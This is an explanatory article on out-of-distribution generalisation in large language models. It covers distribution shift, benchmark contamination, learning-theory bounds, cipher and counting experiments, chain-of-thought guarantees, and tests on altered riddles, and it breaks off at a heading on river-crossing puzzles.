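# Out-of-distribution generalisation in large language models: altered riddles, altered arithmetic and new tasks

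## What counts as outside the training distribution

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. It can use this ability to answer questions, solve problems and write code. Out-of-distribution generalisation is its success on inputs and tasks that its training excluded or made very unlikely. Researchers study it because a model can score highly on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with known answers) and still fail when someone slightly changes one of those problems.

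The change can be a single word. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. If only the second day is changed to Monday, there is no trick, since Monday is the day after Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) put together thirty such pairs to test whether a model works from what a problem states or from the well-known riddle it resembles.

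It is unclear whether the Monday version counts as unfamiliar. Nearly all of its words appear in a riddle that circulates online, but that riddle's answer is wrong for the Monday version. Saying more requires knowing what a model learns from.

### How training determines what is familiar

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest, pretraining, consists of next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each position in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to raise the total log-probability of the tokens that actually came next, which *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes as

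$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}; \theta).$$

A passage that recurs often in the data, such as a popular riddle with its answer, contributes to this sum each time it appears.

Later stages are smaller, and developers aim them at particular skills. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence for a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and included instructions and worked reasoning. A further 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, extended the length of text the model could handle. Then came fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries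 problems and earns a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences (*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, 2025).

Each stage of training can make a new kind of problem familiar. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. They found at least 49.5% of its test problems, word for word, in the reinforcement-learning data of one Olmo 3 variant. A search of only the pretraining text would not have covered that data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

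The training distribution is the probability distribution over texts and tasks from which developers drew examples across all stages of training. An input or task is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it has very low or zero probability under the training distribution. Otherwise it is in-distribution.

### Expected error and four kinds of shift

Let P be the source distribution, which supplies the training examples, and Q the target distribution, which supplies the problems the model has to handle in use or in a test. Both produce pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct answer. If f(x) is the model's answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two expected errors are

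$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

A model's error on a distribution is the share of wrong answers it would give over an endless supply of problems from that distribution. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) that for decades researchers in language processing usually split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part. This procedure estimates the error on P, the distribution the dataset came from, but not the error on a different distribution Q. Learning theory can bound the difference between the two errors only under assumptions about how P and Q are related.

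P and Q can differ in more than one way because a joint probability has two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). The first is how often each input occurs, and the second gives the right answer to that input.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs, same rule | p(x) | Training has sums about apples; the test has the same sums about turbines. |
| Changed rule | p(y \| x) | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. |
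| New combinations of known parts | p(x), though each part is familiar | Training has "jump" and "walk twice"; the test has "jump twice". |
| Greater length | p(x), along one dimension | Training has additions of up to ten digits; the test has twenty. |

The mascara example comes from Hupkes and colleagues. They use the term covariate shift when only the inputs change, label shift (others say concept shift) when only the rule changes, and full shift when both change. By the formula, new combinations and greater length are only special cases of changed inputs. They have their own names, compositional generalisation and length generalisation, because a system that had learned the underlying rule should handle both without new knowledge.

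When a model takes instructions in words, a changed rule is hard to distinguish from a changed input. If the prompt states the new rule, the rule is part of the input x, and the relation between whole prompts and correct answers stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers often convert one shift into the other in this way. The open question is whether the model follows the rule in the prompt when its training favours the usual one. The riddle of the cowboy who leaves on Monday is a similar case, because only the input is new, and ordinary English and the calendar still determine the answer.

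### Why the term is hard to apply

To tell whether a given problem is OOD for a given model, one has to know the training distribution P, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the leading open work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from models whose weights are public but whose pretraining data is not. Hupkes and colleagues met the same problem earlier, when they classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. They needed a category of "assumed shift" for studies that assumed a difference between training and test data, in some cases because the researchers had no access to the training data.

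Having the training corpus does not settle the question either. Almost any newly written sentence has a minute probability, so low probability alone cannot identify unfamiliar inputs. The answer depends on how an input's similarity to the training data is measured. The Monday problem is nearly identical to the Sunday one in wording and structure, but it requires a different method, closer to the one used for a calendar question. An easy logic grid and a very hard one share a structure but require very different amounts of work.

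A training corpus can pass a check for shared wording and still cover every problem in a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's corpus for semantic duplicates, which are training examples from which one could learn to solve a test problem, whatever their wording. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function to flatten a nested list, and the corpus contains a function that does the same job with different names and differently arranged code. Using language models as judges, they found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in a benchmark taken from the contest site CodeForces. They then tried the filters that developers use to remove test problems from training data, many of which look for shared strings of words or characters. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

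The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as non-duplicates. With a hundred candidates per problem, that error rate would produce some spurious matches, so the accuracy of the percentages depends heavily on the second judge, which rechecked the matches. The percentages could also be too low, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some real duplicates.

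A task can also fall outside the training distribution when the problem itself is familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts a new prompt style or tool interface as a shift, and treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution.

### Four substitutes for a known training distribution

Researchers rarely know P, so they use stand-ins for it. The most common is the paired variant, a known problem with a controlled change to its names, numbers, wording, conditions or rules. This design assumes that the original is in the training data and the variant is not, that the two are equally hard, and that each has only the answers the scorer expects. Fascendini and colleagues checked the first assumption by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue verbatim. The last assumption failed for the cowboy riddle.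 The cowboy can arrive at midnight as Sunday begins, stay the night and leave on Sunday morning, whatever his horse's name is, so the researchers accepted that answer too.

Newly written problems need no original. A problem written after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data word for word. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses this idea to compare questions from 2023 with questions from 6 August to the end of 2025, a period after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. This assumes that a new date means new content, which is truer of facts than of methods. A model that cannot name the winner of a recent election lacks a fact, so its failure reveals little about its reasoning, while a mathematics problem written last week may need only a method from an old textbook.

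Other researchers look for new kinds of tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) has models write programs in esoteric programming languages, which few people use for real work, and uses mainstream languages as the in-distribution reference. The abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI are also meant to be a new kind of task. These researchers assume that such tasks were rare in training and have stayed rare, although a well-known benchmark gives developers a reason to train for them. They also assume that models fail because the task is new and not because of some other obstacle, such as syntax that would also confuse an experienced programmer.

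The fourth design trains a small model on data that the researcher controls. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one, character by character, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. The researchers expected the stories to contain no typing errors, so the model would have essentially no experience of them. They could then misspell any share of the words and know how far they had moved from P. None of the other three designs lets the researcher state the shift exactly. However, this design assumes that what holds for a small model and an artificial corpus also holds for a model trained on much of the web.

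### The variant gap

The usual measure for paired variants is the variant gap, which is accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on their variants, in percentage points. If a model solves 184 of 200 original problems (92%) and 150 of the 200 matching variants (75%), the gap is 17 points.

The paired results can also be used to estimate the uncertainty in the 17-point gap. Suppose the model solved 40 problems only in the original form and 6 only as variants, which agrees with the totals (184 − 40 + 6 = 150). The standard error of the gap is then √(46 − 34²/200) / 200, or about 3.2 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 11 to 23 points. With 200 pairs, a gap of two or three points could well be noise.

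A large gap shows that the change affected the model's performance, but not why. The model may have memorised the originals, or the variants may be harder, so some researchers also test people on both versions. A gap near zero is just as ambiguous, because the model might solve both versions by the same sound method, fail on both, or have seen the variants in training. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists a related but broader measure, the difference between performance on in-distribution and OOD datasets, and warns that progress on the former does not always bring progress on the latter.

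### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: web crawlers collect a benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials reproduce its problems, fine-tuning sets include similar questions, and some developers add test items to raise a model's score.

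A score counts correct answers, whether the model recalled them or worked them out. If a model recalls the answers to a share m of the problems and solves a share q of the others, its score is m + (1 − m)q. A model that recalls nothing and solves 90% of the problems scores 90%. A model that recalls 80% of the answers and solves half of the remaining problems also scores 90%, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. On new problems of equal difficulty, the first model would again score 90%, but the second would score 50%.

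Training on some test problems can help with others. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of thought, on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short narratives. A stronger model supplied the worked answers. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, while accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed at about 28%. They use the term "shallow generalisation" for a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because random guessing on the detective stories already yields about 24%, and because in the same experiments training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, a programming benchmark, did improve accuracy on a second programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Still, the MuSR gain fits neither plain recall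 of test items nor a general improvement in reasoning.

Contamination is difficult to detect without access to the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test that compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's items in their published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. A higher probability for the published order shows that the model trained on the file, but the test cannot detect problems that entered the training data as paraphrases or one at a time. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares original with paraphrased items across 47 public models, and finds that contamination raises absolute scores but mostly leaves the ranking of models intact. This is some reassurance for readers who only want to know which model is better, but it is less help in interpreting a score of 90%.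 If training on benchmark items raises accuracy on originals and paraphrases together, as the MuSR result suggests it can, comparing the two will also understate the effect of contamination.

### Thinking mode on and off

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought first, and users can turn this step on or off in many such models. The setting matters a great deal for altered problems, because a model that must answer at once may give the familiar solution, while one that first works through the conditions may account for the cowboy leaving on Monday. Pooling results from both settings would make it hard to tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the settings.

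Some developers offer separate thinking and non-thinking models instead of one model with a switch, and then the training differs too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 share a base model and a first round of fine-tuning on reasoning, but that each then goes through its own preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The two versions therefore differ in training distribution as well as in the length of their reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models without thinking mode, in one case because the long responses kept exceeding the provider's time limit, so their results do not extend to the same models with thinking on.

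## What learning theory says about unfamiliar inputs

Without an assumption about how two distributions are related, a predictor's low error on one guarantees nothing about its error on the other. Suppose an input never occurs in training and its right answer could be yes or no. The training data would be the same in either case, so whichever answer the predictor gives, it is wrong in one of them.

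### A bound on error under shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound on the target error. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then has to work for a new user, whose mail is different. The filter f gives yes-or-no answers and belongs to a class H, the set of predictors that training could produce. With P again for the source distribution and Q for the target,

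$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) + \lambda .$$

The source error R_P(f) is the share of existing users' mail that the filter gets wrong. The divergence d measures how far the two distributions differ in ways that matter to predictors in H. Take two predictors h and h′ and find how often they disagree under P and how often under Q. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair in H can produce:

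$$d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \Big| \Pr_{x \sim P}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \Big| .$$

The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, R_P(h) + R_Q(h), that any single predictor in H achieves. If P and Q have the same inputs but opposite right answers, every predictor's two errors add up to 1, so no predictor can do well on both. Then λ is 1 and the bound places no limit on the target error. If instead the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 1%, the target error is at most 8%.

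To prove the bound, let h* be the predictor with the smallest combined error. On the target distribution Q, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where f and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on Q exceeds their rate on P by at most half the divergence. On P, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

The bound is useful in practice for small classifiers because the divergence can be estimated without labels. One trains a classifier to distinguish old users' mail from new users' mail, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. Some labelled mail from the new users helps further. If training minimises a weighted error, with weight α on the target examples and 1 − α on the source examples, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(d/2 + λ).

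None of the three terms can be computed for a commercial language model. The source error requires a sample from the training distribution, which outsiders do not have. The divergence requires samples from both distributions and a search over every pair of functions the network could represent. Ben-David and colleagues note that even finding the best separating classifier is intractable for most reasonable classes. The sample would also have to be enormous. Their estimate of the divergence comes with an error term of

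$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where m is the number of examples from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and v is the VC dimension of H (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). If v is one billion, which is probably modest for a network with many billions of parameters, the term falls below 0.1 only at about 100 trillion examples from each side. Finally, λ requires right answers for the new task and a search for the best predictor on both distributions. If the new task is whatever users will ask next year, nobody has a sample of it at all.

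The bound also covers only yes-or-no predictions, so it would need extending before it applied to written answers. It is still useful as a list of what must hold for success on familiar inputs to carry over to unfamiliar ones. Any assumption about how the two distributions are related enters through λ, the combined error of the best joint predictor on both. Ben-David and colleagues assume no specific relationship, and they point out that this is why their bound is relative to that predictor's error instead of absolute.

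### Two rules that fit the same training data

Even when λ is zero, so that some predictor is right everywhere, training may not find it, because more than one rule fits the training data and these rules differ on new inputs. This problem is called underdetermination.

A text is riddle-shaped if it has the wording and layout of a well-known riddle. Rule A is to give every riddle-shaped text a trick answer, and rule B is to read what the text says and give a trick answer only if there is a trick. If 99% of the riddle-shaped texts in training contain a trick, the two rules agree on those texts and disagree on the other 1%.

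The training loss separates them only slightly. A model that follows rule B can predict each answer with near certainty, so its loss on the answers is about zero. A model that follows rule A cannot tell the plain texts from the tricky ones. The best it can do is to put probability 0.99 on the trick answer and 0.01 on the plain one, which costs on average

$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$$

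nats per riddle-shaped text (a nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). If one document in 100,000 is riddle-shaped and documents average 1,000 tokens, rule B's advantage over the whole corpus is about 0.00000000056 nats per token. The total loss of a large model is on the order of two nats per token, a few billion times as much. If the corpus holds only 100 riddle-shaped texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them is plain, and then the loss does not favour either rule.

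Rule A scores 99% on new riddle-shaped texts from the training distribution, but 0% on a test made only of plain texts, such as the one about the cowboy who leaves on Monday. Rule B scores 100% on both.

The bound holds in this example but is unhelpful. Suppose H contains only the two rules. They disagree on 1% of the source texts and all of the target texts, so half the divergence is 0.99. Rule B is right on both distributions, so λ is zero. For rule A the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 + 0, or 100%, which equals its error on the target texts. For rule B it is 99%, although B makes no errors. Someone who knew only the source error and the divergence could hardly tell which rule was better.

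The example is unfair to language models in one respect, because Rule B, reading what the text says, lowers the loss on nearly every document in the corpus, not just on riddles. A large model will therefore have learned to do it to some degree, though perhaps not reliably when a text closely resembles a famous riddle.

Neural network researchers call a rule like A a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that psychologists and teachers know of related cases in animals and students. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) likewise name shortcuts as the cause of failures under domain shift, weakness to adversarial inputs and bias towards majority groups.

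When an easy feature is enough to classify the training images correctly, networks tend to learn a rule based on it rather than on the features that define the object, according to earlier work on image classifiers summarised in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022). A classifier may use the background, for instance, and then give a different answer when the same object appears somewhere else. More data does not help if all of it shares the same background. It is harder to say which features are easy for a language model, and answering that requires looking at what next-token prediction rewards.

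### Why probable answers should be easier

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) derive predictions about language models from their training task, next-token prediction (also called autoregression). They argue that a system trained to predict internet text will be influenced by probability even on tasks where probability should not matter, such as reversing a list. They predict higher accuracy when the task is common, when the correct output is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable.

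The case for output probability uses Bayes' rule. A language model has to find the output that is most probable given the input, which is the same as maximising

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text. The likelihood, P(input | output), is therefore zero for every other message, and it should not matter how common the right message is. A trained network, however, estimates the likelihood imperfectly and gives wrong messages a value slightly above zero. Suppose the right message fits the coded text 100 times better than a rival, but the rival is 1,000 times more common as English. Multiplying the two factors then makes the rival ten times more probable. McCoy and colleagues argue that any system that does the job well will behave roughly as if it computed these factors separately, though they do not claim that a network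 actually does so.

The other two predictions follow from how often the model has met a task or input in training. A common task supplies more training examples, and a model will have met the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit". Input probability is expected to matter less than output probability, because it affects the result only where the model depends on having met that particular input, while output probability does so whenever the model is unsure of the answer.

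*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 preprint by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, tests language models on eleven tasks, and the shift cipher is the clearest. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. The high-probability messages were 100 sentences from a news service. For the medium-probability set, another language model replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length. For the low-probability set, the researchers shuffled the words of the medium-probability sentences, leaving the first and last in place. The models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which answered from a simple prompt without a long chain of thought.

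GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the high-probability messages and 13% of the low-probability ones. It correctly encoded 21% of the high-probability sentences in rot-13 and 11% of the low-probability ones. Both models were much better at decoding rot-13 than rot-2, a shift of two places, which is no harder but appears about 60 times less often online. GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent. For example, it decoded a shift-12 sentence about something not exactly planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

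Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly reversed 97% of word lists when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 single-token words, and each got more than 99% right, which suggests that the models' difficulty does not come from reading tokens instead of letters. A stronger objection is that any decoder that uses context should show some gap. A person decoding by hand also notices a slip more easily in an ordinary sentence than in a shuffled one, because the sentence helps them predict the next word. GPT-4 differs in the size of its gap and in replacing unusual messages with plausible ones that the input did not justify.

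McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. This makes the claim more defensible but also harder to refute. A model that gets every cipher right would not count against it, because the account applies where a model still makes errors.

### Reasoning models and probability

Reasoning models are also trained with rewards for correct answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Its worst result was about as good as GPT-4's best, but the gap was slightly larger, at 45 points against GPT-4's 38. o1-preview also tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable, in all four tasks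 where they varied output probability.

o1-preview had much less trouble with rare tasks. On five tasks that each had a common and a rare form, it did about equally well on both, while GPT-4 and the other older models had large gaps on at least some of the tasks. A ceiling effect explains part of o1-preview's similar scores. When the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with the letter i, it did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. For acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens for the second-letter form.

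They offer two explanations. The model may be biased towards probable text as it writes its hidden chain of thought, or towards chains that end in a plausible answer. They could not check either explanation, because OpenAI did not show users the chain.

An example of DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) fits the second explanation. R1 decoded a message of nonsense words correctly, but its reasoning contained repeated doubts about the answer because the result did not make sense in English. When asked to encode a text with a shift of 3, it worked through the intermediate steps correctly but gave a wrong final answer. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, failed on the nonsense words. *CipherBank* (2025), which uses a wider range of ciphers, reports that all the models in its error analysis, including R1, made many errors in decoding names. This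 agrees with the prediction, since names are often improbable strings, but unlike the work of McCoy and colleagues, neither study varied only the output probability.

In counting, another of the original tasks, GPT-4 answered 30 both when there were 30 letters and when there were 29, and 30 is the more common number in text. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in increasingly long sequences. Once a model lost count, its larger errors clustered on round numbers. Across 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on multiplied output tokens by a median of 224, but the median change in how far they could count was zero.

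The round numbers are what one would expect if models favour more probable outputs when the count is uncertain. Dai and Fan explain the lack of benefit from reasoning differently. A chain of thought can store a running value if the text has a landmark to attach it to, but identical items have none. Three of the models they tested went well past their counting limits on tasks where the running value could be written down.

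The cipher percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024 and don't show how well current models would score. The method of predicting which problems will be relatively hard may stay useful for longer. But it should become less reliable as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, because McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from next-token prediction alone.

### A guarantee for new chains of familiar steps

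A written chain of thought can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones. Someone who has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by going through French, without having seen an example of the whole task. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) proves a bound for this case, where the training data contain examples of the individual steps but no complete solution to the new task and no pair of its question and final answer.

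Let the new task take T steps of k tokens each. At every step the model reads the current state (the text in its context window), writes k tokens and adds them to the state. Write f for this one-step predictor and F for the result of applying it T times, and let Q_i be the distribution of states and correct outputs at step i of correct solutions. Then

$$R_Q(F) \;\le\; \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{Q_i}(f).$$

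The errors here are average log-losses per token, capped at B so that one very bad prediction cannot dominate.

The proof follows the chain up to its first mistake. Until then, the model's text is identical to the correct solution, so every state it is given comes from a distribution it was trained on. The chance that the first mistake falls at step i is therefore at most the chance that the model gives a wrong output on the correct state for that step. The proof counts any chain with a mistake as a failure.

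The factor k comes from converting loss into mistakes. The model always picks its most probable token, so if it picks a wrong one, the right one had probability at most 1/2 and a loss of at least log 2. Averaged over a step of k tokens, that mistake may add only (log 2)/k to the loss. The same average loss therefore allows more wrong steps when steps are longer. With an average loss of 0.01, the chance of a wrong step is at most 1.4% if a step is one token and 14% if it is ten.

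The proof needs several assumptions:

- The state must contain everything that determines the next step.
- The model must choose its most probable token every time, with no random sampling.
- The steps of the new task must have the same distribution as the steps in training.
- Training must be supervised, with the correct steps visible. The theory leaves out reinforcement learning and search at test time, both of which matter for current reasoning models.

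The sum can grow with T, even though the factor in front of it does not depend on T. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which a mistake at any step spoils the final answer. If each step fails independently with probability p, the whole chain of T steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T. When p is 0.1%, the probability of failure is 1% after ten steps, 10% after a hundred and 39% after five hundred. A better proof could not remove this growth without further assumptions. Experiments on long series of moves test how errors accumulate in practice.

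A separate term covers the error from learning with finite data. If training supplies n examples of each step, this term grows in proportion to √(T/n). Treating each step separately would give T/√n, but one predictor serves all the steps, so their examples can be pooled. The slower growth in T assumes that n stays fixed. If the total number of examples is fixed, more steps leave fewer examples for each, and the term grows linearly in T.

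The bound is numerically loose. With ten steps of ten tokens each and an average loss of 0.01 at each step, the right-hand side already exceeds B, the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is still useful for showing how error depends on the number and length of the steps.

### Tests on symbol sequences and arithmetic

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Atom-Task, which asks a model to apply a list of operations to a sequence of Greek letters. The five operations include reversing the sequence and doubling every symbol. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 5,000 steps in each condition, either with the intermediate results written out or with only the final answer. Each test set had 500 new problems, and the accuracies below are averages over three training runs.

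| Training data | Chain of thought | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three- and five-step chains | yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Single steps | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three-step chains | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three- and five-step chains | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

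Writing out the steps makes a very large difference, and models trained on short chains do fairly well on chains of nine steps. But the theory concerns models that have seen only single steps, and the model trained that way falls to 22% accuracy at nine steps. Independent mistakes at a constant rate cannot explain so steep a fall. An accuracy of 91.8% over three steps implies about 97% per step, which would give 77% over nine.

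The steps must therefore have become harder as the chains grew, probably because the state in a nine-step problem begins with a list of nine operations, while every single-step example listed only one. If so, the steps were slightly out of distribution, and the experiment violated one of the theorem's assumptions.

Two further tests support the account. In the first, the researchers included one operation only in single-step training examples, never in multi-step chains. Accuracy on nine-step problems was then between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. The highest figure was for reversal, on which a model trained without written steps scored 6%. In the second test, they deleted the input and the list of remaining operations from each written step, so the state no longer held all the necessary information. Average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%, as the assumption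 about the state would suggest.

Their evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a set of worked mathematics problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Training on worked steps raised Llama2-7B's accuracy from 2.5% to 39.1% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 64.4% to 79.2%. Training on final answers alone raised Llama2-7B's only to 8.2% and lowered Qwen2.5-3B's to 19.4%.

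Liang and colleagues then chose training examples that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answers, and accuracy stayed within three points of the earlier figures. They describe this as a shift within one family of problems, so the result cannot show that the models combined familiar steps in a new way. Both models' pretraining data may also have included similar problems.

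A version of the theorem covers steps that differ from those in training. For each step, it adds the largest difference that any predictor in the class could have between its error on the training version and its error on the new one. The guarantee remains useful if all these differences are small. Calculating them for a commercial model would again require its training distribution and the right answers to the new task, so in practice a user has to assume that the new task breaks down into steps the model was trained on.

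## Riddles altered so that the remembered answer is wrong

Some researchers alter a famous riddle so that its usual answer becomes wrong and the right answer becomes easy. A model should then do at least as well as on the original if it works out its answer from the text, and worse if it relies on memory.

### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models both versions of their thirty riddles, ten times each, and report that thinking mode was off throughout. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the models could not reason at length in their visible answers either.

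The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, a variant gap of 34 points. One hundred adults from Princeton University's participant pool each tried six riddles on paper, with no time limit. They solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Since people found the altered riddles easier, the models' lower score on them probably doesn't reflect harder problems.

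| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Gap (points) | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 | 27% |
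| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the rest on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the genuine riddles and the worst on the altered ones, well behind the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4.1.

The researchers explicitly switched thinking off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other eight models at their providers' defaults, so some of those eight may have used hidden reasoning. Any that did had an advantage over the rest. This possibility matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its score is so far from the others.

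In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models invented a trick, such as a pun or a hidden second meaning, where the plain reading was enough. Their use of inventive reasoning fell from 82.7% of answers on genuine riddles to 49.7% on altered ones, so they were not simply giving every riddle-shaped text a trick answer. People's use of it fell further, from 63.3% to 11.6%.

The memorisation check, in which each model had to continue a riddle from its first 40%, links these mistakes to the training data. Models that reproduced more riddles almost word for word also solved more of the genuine ones (a rank correlation of 0.88 across the nine models). When a model's recall of a particular riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

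The second effect is modest. It would lower a 50% chance of success to about 43%, so word-for-word recall explains only part of a 34-point gap. A model can also have learned a riddle without being able to recite it, as with Qwen3.5, which reproduced only one riddle closely but paraphrased many. Recall doesn't always lead to the old answer either. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones.

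The human comparison is also limited, because the researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. Few of the people in the results therefore had a remembered answer to mislead them. Their scores show that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals. Someone who had heard the original many times might well make the same mistake as the models.

One could also defend the models' answers as rational. If nearly every riddle-like text in training had a trick, it is reasonable to expect one in the next. The wording also encourages this. One altered riddle describes a boat filled with people, with more than a single person on board, and asks how that is possible, which nobody would normally ask unless there was a catch. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models were still inferring from the text's form, however rationally, and did not check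 whether the content called for a trick. This describes the errors well, though "did not check" is too strong for models that gave up the trick in a third of cases. The people in the study read the same odd questions and rarely invented a trick.

### A river crossing with nothing to solve

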